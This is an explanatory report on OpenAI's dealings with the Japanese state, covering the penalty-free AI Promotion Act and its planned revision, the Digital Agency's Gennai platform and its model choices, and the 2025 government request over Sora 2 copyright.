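# OpenAI and the Japanese government: the Digital Agency, the AI Promotion Act and the AI Safety Institute

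## The AI Promotion Act and OpenAI's view of it

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, opened an office in Tokyo in April 2024, its first in Asia. Since then it has supplied AI models to the Japanese state, come under Japan's first law on AI, and worked with the state on how to test AI systems for safety. That law is the AI Promotion Act of 2025, which official translations call the "AI Act". Under it, the government must promote AI and may investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but the act contains no fines. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would add penalties.

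### The public bodies involved

The Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, leads on AI policy and staffs the AI Strategic Headquarters, a committee of the whole Cabinet created by the Act. According to the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the prime minister chairs the Headquarters, which drafts the national AI plan and coordinates the ministries. It may request documents and explanations from public bodies. It may also ask anyone else, including companies, to cooperate where it finds this "particularly necessary", though the Act sets no consequence for refusing.

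The Digital Agency manages the government's computer systems and runs Gennai, the AI platform for government employees. Its leverage over OpenAI comes from being a customer, since it decides which models Gennai offers. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), established in February 2024, develops methods and guidance for evaluating AI safety. It is not a regulator and cannot require a company to hand over a model.

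The Personal Information Protection Commission has stronger powers than any of these. It enforces Japan's personal data law and can order a company to change how it handles data, with criminal penalties if the company disobeys. In June 2023, two years before the AI Promotion Act existed, the commission publicly cautioned OpenAI against collecting sensitive personal data without consent.

### How Japan arrived at a law without penalties

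In early 2024 Japan seemed to be heading for much stricter AI rules. In February a concept paper from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party recommended new regulation of large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind services such as ChatGPT, and in May a Cabinet Office white paper recommended the same. Within a year the government had dropped the idea. Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, traces this change in the CSIS paper *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*.

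Most of the reasons Habuka gives are political. Donald Trump won the US election and repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the European Union began to worry that its AI law had gone too far. In Japan, the Liberal Democrats lost their majority in the October 2024 election, which made any ambitious bill hard to pass. Habuka also mentions a technical difficulty, which is that regulators had only limited means of assessing how safe an advanced model is.

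The government also had an economic motive, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. In *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, FPF notes that Japan ranked twelfth in the world for private AI investment in Stanford University's 2024 index. FPF believes the government left out strict rules and penalties to attract investment and encourage experimentation.

An expert panel set out the new approach in an interim report in December 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the panel wanted a law to help the government gain developers' cooperation after a serious AI-related problem, and that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told officials to prepare one promptly. In its final report, from February 2025, the panel preferred existing laws for each sector and voluntary measures by companies. It rejected regulating only large models and said any later rules should be based on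 actual risk, not model size.

Ishiba described a slightly tougher law to parliament. According to Habuka, he promised legislation under which the government would issue guidance first and take stronger measures if that failed. The Act provides for guidance but covers stronger measures only with a general phrase, discussed below.

The Cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Parliament passed it on 28 May. Most of it took effect on 4 June, and the chapters on the national plan and the Headquarters followed on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's Japanese page on the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. The page presents the law as a response to Japan's lag in developing and using AI and to many citizens' unease about the risks.

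### What the Act asks of a company

The main provision for business is Article 7. It covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, which clearly includes OpenAI. Such a company should "endeavor" to use AI actively to become more efficient and to create new industries. It also "must cooperate" with measures that national and local governments take under the Act.

Commentators disagree about how binding that second duty is. The official translation uses "must cooperate" for businesses in Article 7 and "endeavor to cooperate" for universities and research institutes in Article 6, so the drafters seem to have intended a firmer duty for businesses. FPF, however, describes the duty on businesses as one to "endeavor to cooperate", a familiar type of provision in Japanese law that asks for reasonable efforts and is not binding. The difference is small in practice because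 the Act sets no penalty for breaking either duty.

What a company has to cooperate with depends on other documents, which the Act requires the government to write. Article 13 calls for guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI, in line with international norms. The Headquarters published them on 19 December 2025. The law firm White & Case, in White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*, summarises their general policy:

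- match precautions to the level of risk;
- involve the people whom a system affects;
- govern a system over its whole life, from development to use;
- respond quickly as risks change.

The guidelines add expectations for businesses on transparency, safety, continuity of service and data handling. They explicitly cover overseas businesses. They are not binding, as the lawyer Akira Komatsu points out in Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

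Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet must approve and publish. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. The English version, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), sets the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Its policies cover the use, development and governance of AI, and society's adaptation to it. Of a draft AI budget of 502.7 billion yen for fiscal 2026, White & Case count 455.9 billion for development and 1.1 billion, about 0.2 per cent of the total, for governance.

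The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) replaced the first plan in July 2026. It keeps the first plan's ambition but discusses risks at greater length, including the possibility that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, could find and attack security holes unaided. It promises a review of existing systems, "including those under the AI Act".

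### Article 16 and what follows a refusal

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to enforcement. Under it, the government gathers information on AI in Japan and abroad. It also analyses cases in which developing or using AI for a wrongful purpose, or with inappropriate methods, infringed citizens' rights and interests, and then considers countermeasures. Based on the results, it gives guidance, advice or information to companies and others, or takes "other necessary measures".

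The Act does not explicitly say that it applies to foreign companies such as OpenAI. Komatsu writes that the debates in parliament made clear that the government expects it to, and the December 2025 guidelines also suggest this. In October 2025, the government raised the possibility of applying Article 16 to OpenAI over its video generator, Sora 2.

If a foreign developer ignores a request for information, the government can repeat the request as formal guidance and then publicize the case. Komatsu says that the government may disclose relevant information about a company that breaches its obligations, including the company's name where necessary. FPF, which attributes this possibility to Japanese press reports, thinks it could deter noncompliance because Japanese businesses value reputation so highly.

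Article 16 does not mention publishing names. The power to do so has to rest on the words about providing information or on "other necessary measures", and there is no procedure or test for when publication is justified. Because it depends on interpreting a general clause, it is a weaker tool than a sanction defined in law. It probably works best on companies that need Japanese customers or government contracts, and OpenAI has both.

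The strongest measure under the Act is publicity, as it provides for no binding orders, inspections or fines. To go further, the government would have to use older laws, which apply to AI companies as they do to everyone else. Under the personal data law, the commission can issue orders. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets developers copy works to train AI without permission, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. It does not protect outputs that reproduce a protected work, but the state cannot simply order the developer to stop producing them, and the rights holder usually has to go to court.

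In December 2025 the government's intellectual property office released a draft "Principle Code" for generative AI companies, which, like the Act, has no fines. According to White & Case, a company would either state publicly how it follows the code or explain why it does not. A company following the code would, among other things, give an overview of its training data and tell a rights holder with a possible legal claim whether certain web pages were used to train a model.

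### OpenAI's Japan Economic Blueprint

OpenAI gave its view on 22 October 2025 in *AI in Japan*, an 18-page policy paper that it calls its Japan Economic Blueprint. The paper mentions the AI Promotion Act once, as an example of "innovation-friendly policies". OpenAI says that these policies and Japan's "unique intellectual property environment" make the country highly attractive to AI developers. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI adds that Japan's approach can become "a global model for the responsible use of AI".

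Most of the paper is an economic case for AI. It cites an estimate by Mizuho's research arm that full use of AI could raise Japan's GDP by a cumulative 140 trillion yen, and one by the Daiwa Institute of Research that generative AI alone could add 16.2 per cent to real GDP. Both are estimates of AI's potential if the whole country adopted it, not forecasts. The paper then groups its recommendations under three pillars.

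OpenAI's legal requests are in the pillar on inclusive access to AI. OpenAI wants Japan to keep and develop its flexible intellectual property rules. It also wants specific guidelines that make the law more predictable, based on the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance on AI and copyright. It proposes that Japan then present the result to the world as a "Japan model" that balances innovation with the protection of creators. The paper does not specify where that balance lies, or what creators should be able to do if they object to the use of their work.

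The second pillar is infrastructure. OpenAI's requests include subsidies and tax incentives for data centres in rural areas, new renewable power to run them, and faster growth of domestic chip production. The third pillar is education, with AI literacy taught from primary school onwards and a large retraining programme for adults. The wording is odd throughout. OpenAI writes "we will provide subsidies and tax incentives" as if it were the government, so the passage makes sense only as a text for the government to adopt.

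The paper covers safety only briefly. It mentions false outputs and data leaks in finance, and the worry that pupils who rely on AI may think less for themselves. It does not discuss evaluating models for dangerous abilities, and it does not mention Japan AISI or Article 16, which the government was raising with OpenAI that same month. An economic blueprint need not cover everything, but this is OpenAI's fullest public statement on Japanese AI policy, and it praises the Act for avoiding burdens without discussing the powers the Act grants.

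OpenAI seems to have played little visible part in making the Act. When the Cabinet Office sought comments on the expert panel's interim report in early 2025, it received 4,557 and listed all 38 organisations that had sent them. The list includes Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SoftBank, but not OpenAI. Speakers from Google, Microsoft and Meta's Japanese company had appeared at an earlier hearing of the panel, according to Cabinet Office minutes. There is no known published submission by OpenAI to a Japanese consultation on the Act.

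### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's other instrument for AI developers is the Hiroshima AI Process, which it started in 2023 while chairing the G7 group of rich democracies. By the end of that year, the group had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. Under the voluntary code, these organisations should identify and reduce risks before and after release, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and invest in security.

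The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, handles reporting on the code. It tested a questionnaire with developers in 2024 and opened the finished reporting framework in February 2025, naming OpenAI among the companies that had pledged to complete the first round. Companies describe their own practices in these reports, which outsiders can compare and quote back to them, but the reports are not an independent check.

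The Hiroshima AI Process matters for the Act because Article 13 ties the Japanese guidelines to international norms, which Japan did much to write. A company that follows the Hiroshima code should find little that is unfamiliar in the December 2025 guidelines.

### The argument over the light touch

Habuka makes the best case for Japan's choice. He argues that AI mostly amplifies existing risks and seldom creates new kinds. If so, the laws on privacy, copyright, finance or medicine already cover the relevant harms, and the government's job is to explain how they apply. He wants it to publish legal interpretations, model contracts and methods for evaluating safety, partly because start-ups cannot afford to work these out alone. FPF reports a related argument, which the government favours, that detailed rules written in advance would soon be out of date.

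Habuka attaches the condition, however, that the government should collect information to learn good practice and not to shame the companies that supply it. Otherwise, he argues, companies that cooperate will be criticized for what they disclose, while those that refuse will escape scrutiny. He also objected to the expert panel's closed meetings. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation, made a similar complaint in June 2026. It protested in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the consultation on the second Basic Plan had lasted less than a week, and said that the process for the guidelines had been much the same.

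The bluntest opposition comes from the Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗. Its article *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き/罰則なし 権利保護置き去り* (2026) attacked the principles for generative AI companies in August 2026, after an expert panel had approved them. The headline calls the regulation gutted and the protection of rights left behind. The newspaper objects that rules meant to address fears about copyright have neither legal force nor penalties.

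Others wanted firmer law while still pursuing growth. In June 2026, Takafumi Ochiai, Makiko Nakamuro and other members of the government's regulatory reform council argued that rules should be modernised, not merely loosened. In *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (落合, 中室 and colleagues, 2026), they accept new or stronger rules where the risk calls for them and ask for better enforcement so that companies compete on equal terms.

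By the autumn the government had moved in this direction, and a Cabinet Office working group began to review the law on 28 October 2026. The news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun) summarises the minutes, which do not identify speakers, in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). One member said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places and not in others. Another pointed out that the article presupposes that an infringement has already happened, so it is doubtful whether the government can use it to demand a report when harm is only likely. Members also worried that vague thresholds would frighten companies off, and that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only domestic firms.

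The strongest evidence against the voluntary model is in the group's draft outline of 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), the outline records that some businesses did not cooperate with government inquiries under Article 16. It does not identify the businesses or the inquiries, so it does not link OpenAI to them. Still, this is close to what Habuka had warned of, that a company could refuse without consequences.

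The outline would keep the existing approach for most AI but add rules for highly capable systems that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, or that might cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. Providers of these systems would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The state could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders. Companies would face penalties for ignoring those demands, but not directly for failing to take precautions. The rules would cover foreign services once they reached a certain level of use in Japan. The government had rejected a special regime for the largest models in early 2025, but the outline would create one based on capability instead of size.

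Before drafting the outline, the working group heard from six companies on 11 November. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. It also proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process should count towards any legal duty to report. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed obligations that apply before a model's release. OpenAI's Japanese company also spoke, but the Cabinet Office lists its presentation as "non-public", so it is unknown whether OpenAI still favours a law without penalties.

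On 27 November a government panel presented the outline of a bill. The news agency Jiji Press, in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), reported that it would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to parliament. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, says the planned penalties include fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison, and that the bill would allow on-site inspections. These details remain uncertain until the bill appears. If they are right, the fine would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the power to inspect and give orders would be the larger change.

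## The Digital Agency agreement and the Gennai platform

On 2 October 2025, OpenAI and the Digital Agency announced that they would work together on AI for the civil service. The agency already had an AI platform, Gennai, which its staff had used since May. Gennai has since spread across the central government, but there is little public evidence that it uses OpenAI's technology.

### What the two sides announced

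OpenAI (2025) announced that civil servants would get access to Gennai, which it described as new and "powered by OpenAI's advanced AI technology". This was misleading, because Gennai was five months old and the agency already used AI from OpenAI's competitors. According to The Japan Times, the agency said that it already used tools from other American companies, and it promised tools built on OpenAI's models only to its own employees.

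The agency was also considering developing an application for administrative work with OpenAI. It wanted other ministries to adopt generative AI services as early as fiscal 2026, which began in April 2026. But it would share anything it built with OpenAI with those ministries only once the systems were secure enough. OpenAI said it was pursuing certification under the Information system Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP), Japan's security assessment of cloud services for government use.

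OpenAI's announcement does not specify the model, price or number of users, and neither side appears to have published a contract. The announcement's passage on OpenAI's support for the Hiroshima AI Process is longer than the one on Gennai.

Little seems to have come of the agreement. The Digital Agency's overview page, *Government AI GENAI*, lists its announcements about the platform up to 30 October 2026, and only the one from October 2025 names OpenAI. None of them concerns a joint application. The agency did commission a tool for drafting parliamentary answers, but from a Japanese company, NTT Docomo Business. Digital Minister Masaaki Taira was also criticising OpenAI over Sora 2 within days of the agreement.

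### How Gennai works

Gennai is a website with more than 40 AI applications. An employee picks one and types a request or uploads a file. Some applications first search official documents for relevant passages. Gennai then sends the employee's input and any passages it found to a large language model, which writes the answer. The models run on the Government Cloud, a group of commercial cloud services that the agency has approved for public bodies.

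Some applications are for general office work, such as chat, translation and transcription. Others are specific to government, including Lawsy, which writes detailed reports in answer to questions about legislation, and one that searches past answers to parliament. The agency is also buying the text of the official gazette from May 1947 onward for the applications to use.

The agency's staff build most of the applications themselves. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, building the platform in-house let the agency meet government security standards while allowing officials to work with sensitive material. Agency staff may enter "Confidentiality 2" information, the middle of the government's three grades, but other ministries set their own limits.

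Digital Agency slides from September 2026 describe further safeguards. The agency's contracts forbid suppliers from training their models on what employees enter or receive, and the processing takes place in Japan. The website is based on open-source code from Amazon's cloud business. The agency keeps the platform's components largely independent of each other to avoid depending on any one product.

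This design allows Gennai to use models from several suppliers, but Gennai does not offer every model on the Government Cloud. In October 2025, the models on the cloud included OpenAI's GPT-4o, through Microsoft's Azure, and its gpt-oss models, through Oracle, according to a presentation by the agency's chief cloud officer the following month. Gennai's chat application offered only three models that November, two from Anthropic and one from Amazon. The latest known chat list, in Digital Agency slides from August 2026, has four models from the same two companies.

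| Developer | Examples on the Government Cloud, October 2025 | Gennai chat, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (Azure); gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (Oracle) | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (Amazon) | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google Cloud) | None |
| Amazon | Not among the examples | Nova Lite |
| Meta | Llama (Oracle) | None |
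| Cohere | Cohere models (Oracle) | None |

In Digital Agency slides from May 2026, the chat lists for March and May of that year contain no OpenAI model either. The agency has not explained why, but GPT-4o's age may be one reason. It came out in May 2024, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only weeks old in October 2025. The chief cloud officer said that the agency was looking for ways to offer new models as soon as they appeared.

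These lists cover only chat. The agency does not publish the models behind most other applications, so some of those applications may use OpenAI's. The agency may also have given its staff an OpenAI tool separately. Going by the published lists, OpenAI's share of chat use would be zero, but its share of all use is unknown.

### ISMAP and access to other ministries

Under ISMAP, an approved outside auditor checks a cloud provider's security, and public bodies can then buy from providers on the official register without doing their own assessments, as Microsoft explains to its customers. Ministries should in principle choose from this register, but TIMEWELL, a technology vendor, says they can buy elsewhere if no registered service has the function they need.

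OpenAI has made no known announcement that it has obtained the certification, and its current status is unclear. Certification would matter most if OpenAI wanted to sell ChatGPT or another service directly to ministries. Ministries can use OpenAI's models without it through Microsoft's cloud, which is on the register. Any lack of certification therefore probably does not explain why Gennai's chat has no OpenAI model.

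TIMEWELL says the indirect route lacks clear public guidance on how to divide responsibility when a registered service passes requests to OpenAI's models. The company that runs the service has to work out its own position.

### From one agency to 180,000 employees

The agency opened Gennai to its staff of about 1,200 in May 2025. By the end of July, about 950 of them had used it a total of more than 65,000 times, according to the Digital Agency (2025). Between 292 and 385 people used it each week. The agency broke down these figures by application, not by supplier. One of the ten most popular applications was Gemini Playground, a web search tool that shares its name with Google's models.

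The larger rollout began on 19 December 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the AI Strategic Headquarters that more than 100,000 government employees should be able to use Gennai from May 2026. Nineteen ministries and agencies started trials in January. The Digital Agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project of Government AI "GENNAI"* describes the pilot it then planned for about 180,000 employees from May 2026 to March 2027. The pilot covers 39 public bodies, with all staff at ministry headquarters and some in regional offices.

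About 100,000 employees had access on 29 May 2026, so the agency roughly met the prime minister's target. The remaining 80,000, including staff at the defence, education, health and economy ministries, were to follow from June.

These figures show how many people have access to Gennai, and no government-wide count of actual users is known. Official documents sometimes fail to distinguish access from use. In the second AI Basic Plan of July 2026, the Cabinet Office writes that 180,000 government employees are advancing the use of AI, but the Digital Agency's overview page, with entries up to the end of October, still says that about 180,000 "are expected to have access" during fiscal 2026.

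According to Digital Today, a minister told parliament in May 2026 that staff had drafted his answer with Gennai and checked the facts before he approved it. When asked how much AI contributed to such answers, he said it was hard to give a number.

The government set aside 4.4 billion yen for Gennai and related projects in its supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. KDDI supports users and NTT Data develops the platform. OpenAI is not among the contractors that the agency listed in May 2026, although a company could also supply models through a cloud provider.

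In October 2026 the agency added tools for longer tasks, including Agent Chat, which lets employees build AI agents to carry out a series of steps. The agency began rolling out Agent Chat on 20 October and planned to follow it by about December with GENAI Workbench, a personal development environment, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表*. In its September slides, the agency compares the two tools to Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Claude Code.

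The trial version of the tool for parliamentary answers followed on 30 October. Its planned functions were to analyse a question, search for sources, draft a reply, predict follow-up questions and check for contradictions. To improve its accuracy, the agency recruited 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries as evaluators. Officials still finalise the answers and make the policy decisions, according to News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*.

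Full use of Gennai should begin in fiscal 2027, which starts that April. The ministries will then have to pay for it from their own budgets, so their spending may be a better measure of its usefulness than the number of people with access.

### Avoiding dependence on one supplier

The second AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted nine months after the OpenAI agreement, says the government will run Gennai "without excessive dependence on any particular business operator or foundation model" and calls this an example of "AI Sovereignty". In May the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党) had already proposed a shift from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty" in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). As the Basic Plan uses the term, Japan must be able to choose its AI and keep it running, but does not have to build everything itself.

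On 21 July, a week after the Basic Plan, the Cabinet approved a digital policy plan with more specific goals. It calls for the state to keep control of its AI, be able to replace any part of it, and withstand a supplier cutting off service. These goals cover data, computing power and operations as well as models. During fiscal 2026 the agency is to compare several models, including for any bias towards particular values. In fiscal 2027 it is to develop a system that assigns tasks to different Japanese and foreign models and can switch between them if a supplier fails or withdraws.

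The OpenAI agreement does not conflict with this policy, since neither side described OpenAI as the only supplier. The current chat list fits the policy less well because all four models come from Anthropic and Amazon, and the Claude models in the chief cloud officer's examples also ran on Amazon's cloud. Adding OpenAI would make Gennai less dependent on these two companies, but because OpenAI is also American, it would not reduce Gennai's dependence on the United States.

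### Foreign or Japanese models

The best argument for foreign models is quality. The agency says it selects models mainly on performance, wherever they come from, and that it runs its own tests of their accuracy, safety and suitability for government work. An official drafting a legal text needs the model that makes the fewest mistakes. Under the agency's rules on training and on processing in Japan, using a foreign model also doesn't have to mean sending data abroad.

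Those rules would not help if a supplier withdrew its model. In August 2026, government experts discussing national security raised this risk and the risk of data extraction, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Japan Assesses Risks of Relying on Foreign AI for National Security*. Japan could keep running OpenAI's gpt-oss models without the company's help because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But it would still depend on OpenAI or another developer for better versions.

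The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) gives several reasons for using Japanese models. The agency considers it especially important for administrative work that models suit Japanese vocabulary and respect Japanese culture and values. Feedback from officials could help developers improve their models, and government purchases would give the developers steady demand. The agency also wants Japan to have more autonomy in AI.

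Gennai's first Japanese model was a translation tool from the company Preferred Networks, which the agency introduced for its own staff in December 2025, as it announced in the Digital Agency's *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"*. In May 2026 the agency signed contracts to try five general models:

- tsuzumi 2 from NTT Data;
- Sarashina3 mini from SoftBank;
- cotomi v3 from NEC;
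- Takane 32B from Fujitsu;
- PLaMo 2.0 Prime from Preferred Networks.

The agency planned to compare the models from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks directly with Claude and Amazon Nova, using a design described in eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). The Japanese models run on Sakura Cloud, the only Japanese-developed service in the Government Cloud. Employees at the agency and several ministries see answers in random order without knowing which model produced them. The agency scheduled several rounds between September and November 2026 and plans to publish a summary of the results this winter.

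The test may be inconclusive. Employees can prefer a less accurate answer, as eWeek points out. The agency also intends to assess reliability and cost, but by August it had not published the sample size, the mix of tasks or its method for counting errors. The Japanese models run on a different cloud, so it may also be hard to tell whether a problem comes from the model or from the computers running it.

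The agency planned to invite bids in November 2026 for Japanese models to use from fiscal 2027, and to choose among them after testing. Its aim of buying the best models could then conflict with its aim of supporting Japanese developers. If the Japanese models do clearly worse than foreign ones, the agency could still use them for simpler work, such as translation, and keep foreign models for harder tasks. That would give Japanese companies some business but leave the government dependent on foreign suppliers for the work where those suppliers are hardest to replace.

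## The government's request to OpenAI over Sora 2

In October 2025 the Japanese government asked OpenAI to stop its new video generator, Sora 2, from infringing copyright in anime and manga. A Japanese regulator had publicly confronted OpenAI over personal data in 2023.

### The privacy warning of June 2023

The Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI on 1 June 2023. It announced the warning the next day and also cautioned the public about generative AI services. Its main concern was sensitive personal data, such as medical histories and criminal records, which it told OpenAI not to collect for machine learning without the person's consent. Copying large parts of the web inevitably captures some of this data, so the commission also wanted OpenAI to minimise the sensitive data in what it had collected, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PPC order in the investigation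 into OpenAI ChatGPT compliance*. It also asked OpenAI to explain in Japanese how it uses personal data.

Despite that title, the warning was administrative guidance under Article 147 of the personal data law, not an order, as the law firm Atsumi & Sakai explains in *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023). A company can lawfully decline to follow guidance, but the commission could have moved on to a binding order. It said it might take further action if it had more concerns, according to TRT World's *Japan raises concerns over ChatGPT-maker's data collection practices* (2023).

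The commission was the second regulator to act against OpenAI, after Italy's. In *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny*, Sakamaki (2023) called the guidance "only a slap on the hand" but expected Japan to watch generative AI more closely. It is unclear what OpenAI changed in response.

### Sora 2 and the request

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. The model turns a written prompt into a high-definition video of up to 20 seconds with sound, and it launched with an app for sharing the videos, according to Engadget's *Japan asks OpenAI not to infringe on 'irreplaceable' manga and anime content*. Comics Beat reported that users soon filled social media with videos of characters from Pokémon, Dragon Ball and Mario. Other videos closely resembled the series Bleach and the film Spirited Away.

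Much of the dispute was about whether OpenAI should have an opt-in policy, which would require a rights holder's permission before Sora could generate a character. OpenAI had started with an opt-out policy, under which Sora could generate the character unless the rights holder objected. Opting out puts the work on the rights holder: a small manga publisher would have to learn that the app existed, check what its users were making and file an objection.

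The Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat sent its request on 6 October, four days after OpenAI and the Digital Agency announced their agreement on Gennai. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property and AI strategy, made the request public on 10 October, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Kiuchi called anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures" and said the government had asked OpenAI not to do anything that could infringe copyright. The request was modest, since the law already required this of OpenAI.

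Digital Minister Masaaki Taira, whose agency had just become OpenAI's partner, went further. He wanted OpenAI to get permission from rights holders in advance, pay them, and delete videos when they asked.

Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and ruling-party lawmaker, warned of "serious legal and political problems". According to The Decoder, Shiozaki suggested that the government could use Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act if the violations continued. But the Act gave Japan no legal basis to force OpenAI to comply, according to heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*.

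It is unclear whether the government ever formally used Article 16 against OpenAI, as Kiuchi spoke only of a request. A photograph in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* shows Shiozaki, who has since become state minister at the Cabinet Office, speaking at the working group's meeting on 27 November 2026, the day the government outlined its bill to add penalties.

### Why training can be lawful when the video is not

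Suppose an AI developer copies every episode of a Japanese studio's anime series to train a video model. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act normally allows this without the studio's permission, because the developer is copying the episodes for analysis and not for anyone's enjoyment. The developer would need permission if the copying unreasonably harmed the studio. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that this depends on the nature of the work and the circumstances. For example, if the studio sold the episodes as a dataset for AI training, the developer might have to pay for them.

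A user then asks the finished model for the fox detective on a beach, gets a video with the same face and coat, and posts it online. People now watch the character for entertainment, so Article 30-4 no longer covers the use. A court would consider whether the video is recognisably similar to the studio's drawings and whether it derives from them. Both are likely here, since the developer trained the model on the episodes and the user asked for the character by name. Posting the video without permission would then infringe the studio's copyright. A video of a new animal detective in the same general style probably would not infringe it, because copyright protects particular drawings and not a style.

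It is less certain who would be liable. The user posted the video, but the developer's model made it, and the developer may also run the app that distributes it. The studio would probably have to sue to settle the question.

The example also shows why an opt-out policy fits badly with Japanese law. Anyone who publishes a recognisable character normally needs the owner's permission, and the owner's failure to object does not count as permission. In its Blueprint on 22 October, OpenAI praised Japan's "unique intellectual property environment". The praise made sense for training, but the same law was much less helpful to OpenAI over Sora's videos.

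### OpenAI's answer and the end of Sora

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded to the complaints in a blog post by 4 October, before the Cabinet Office sent its request. In *Sora update #1*, Altman wrote that many rights holders were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to decide how people could use their characters, "including not at all". He promised them more detailed controls, including a way to block characters, and planned to share revenue with those who allowed their use, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025). He also admitted that some videos might get through that shouldn't. The post mentions Japan to praise its "remarkable creative output" and users' connection to it.

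Cartoon Brew, a news site about animation, saw the post as a retreat from the opt-out policy. After Kiuchi's statement, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was still using that policy and had given few details of the improvements. The two accounts are compatible because Altman promised that rights holders would decide, but did not plainly state what Sora would do if an owner had not replied. By mid-October, OpenAI had promised controls and planned to share revenue, but it had not clearly adopted the opt-in rule that Taira wanted.

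OpenAI later made a deal with Disney that came closer to Taira's idea. Disney licensed its characters, and Sora was to start generating videos of them in early 2026. The deal ended when Sora did, according to a Hollywood Reporter story cited by VentureBeat.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The website and app shut down on 26 April, less than seven months after Sora 2 came out, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI set 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other companies build Sora into their products. Sora therefore closed too soon to tell whether the promised controls would satisfy Japanese rights holders.

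The closure ended the problem of Sora's anime videos, but it does not seem to have been prompted by copyright or meant as a concession to Japan. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that a spokesperson cited the need to focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the Sora team would work on simulating the world to advance robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) also points to competition from Anthropic and Google.

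### Did the request make a difference?

A defender of Japan's approach could call the case a success. The government complained within a week of the release, and although it could not threaten a fine, OpenAI soon offered rights holders more control. A lawsuit would have taken far longer. OpenAI also had reasons to listen, since it had just begun working with the Digital Agency and wanted to influence how Japan developed its copyright rules.

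The dates count against this view, because Altman had already promised the controls when the Cabinet Office sent its request. The promise was not specific to Japan either, as Altman wanted to "apply the same standard towards everyone". OpenAI had faced a wider backlash from the first days after the release, which explains the promise better. Japanese fans, creators and politicians were part of that backlash, so Japan may still have influenced OpenAI before the formal request. The request may also have led OpenAI to filter Japanese characters more strictly afterwards, but there is no clear evidence that it did.

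The AI Promotion Act probably mattered even less. It gave Shiozaki a provision to cite, but the Cabinet Office could have sent the same request without it. The privacy commission's 2023 guidance to OpenAI was also not binding, but the commission could have followed it with a binding order. In 2025 the next step under the Act would have been more guidance and perhaps more bad publicity for OpenAI.

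### The principles of August 2026

The government's next step on AI and copyright was also voluntary. On 24 October 2025, two weeks after Kiuchi's statement, its expert group on intellectual property met for the first time since April 2024. Sora 2 may have been one reason, given the timing.

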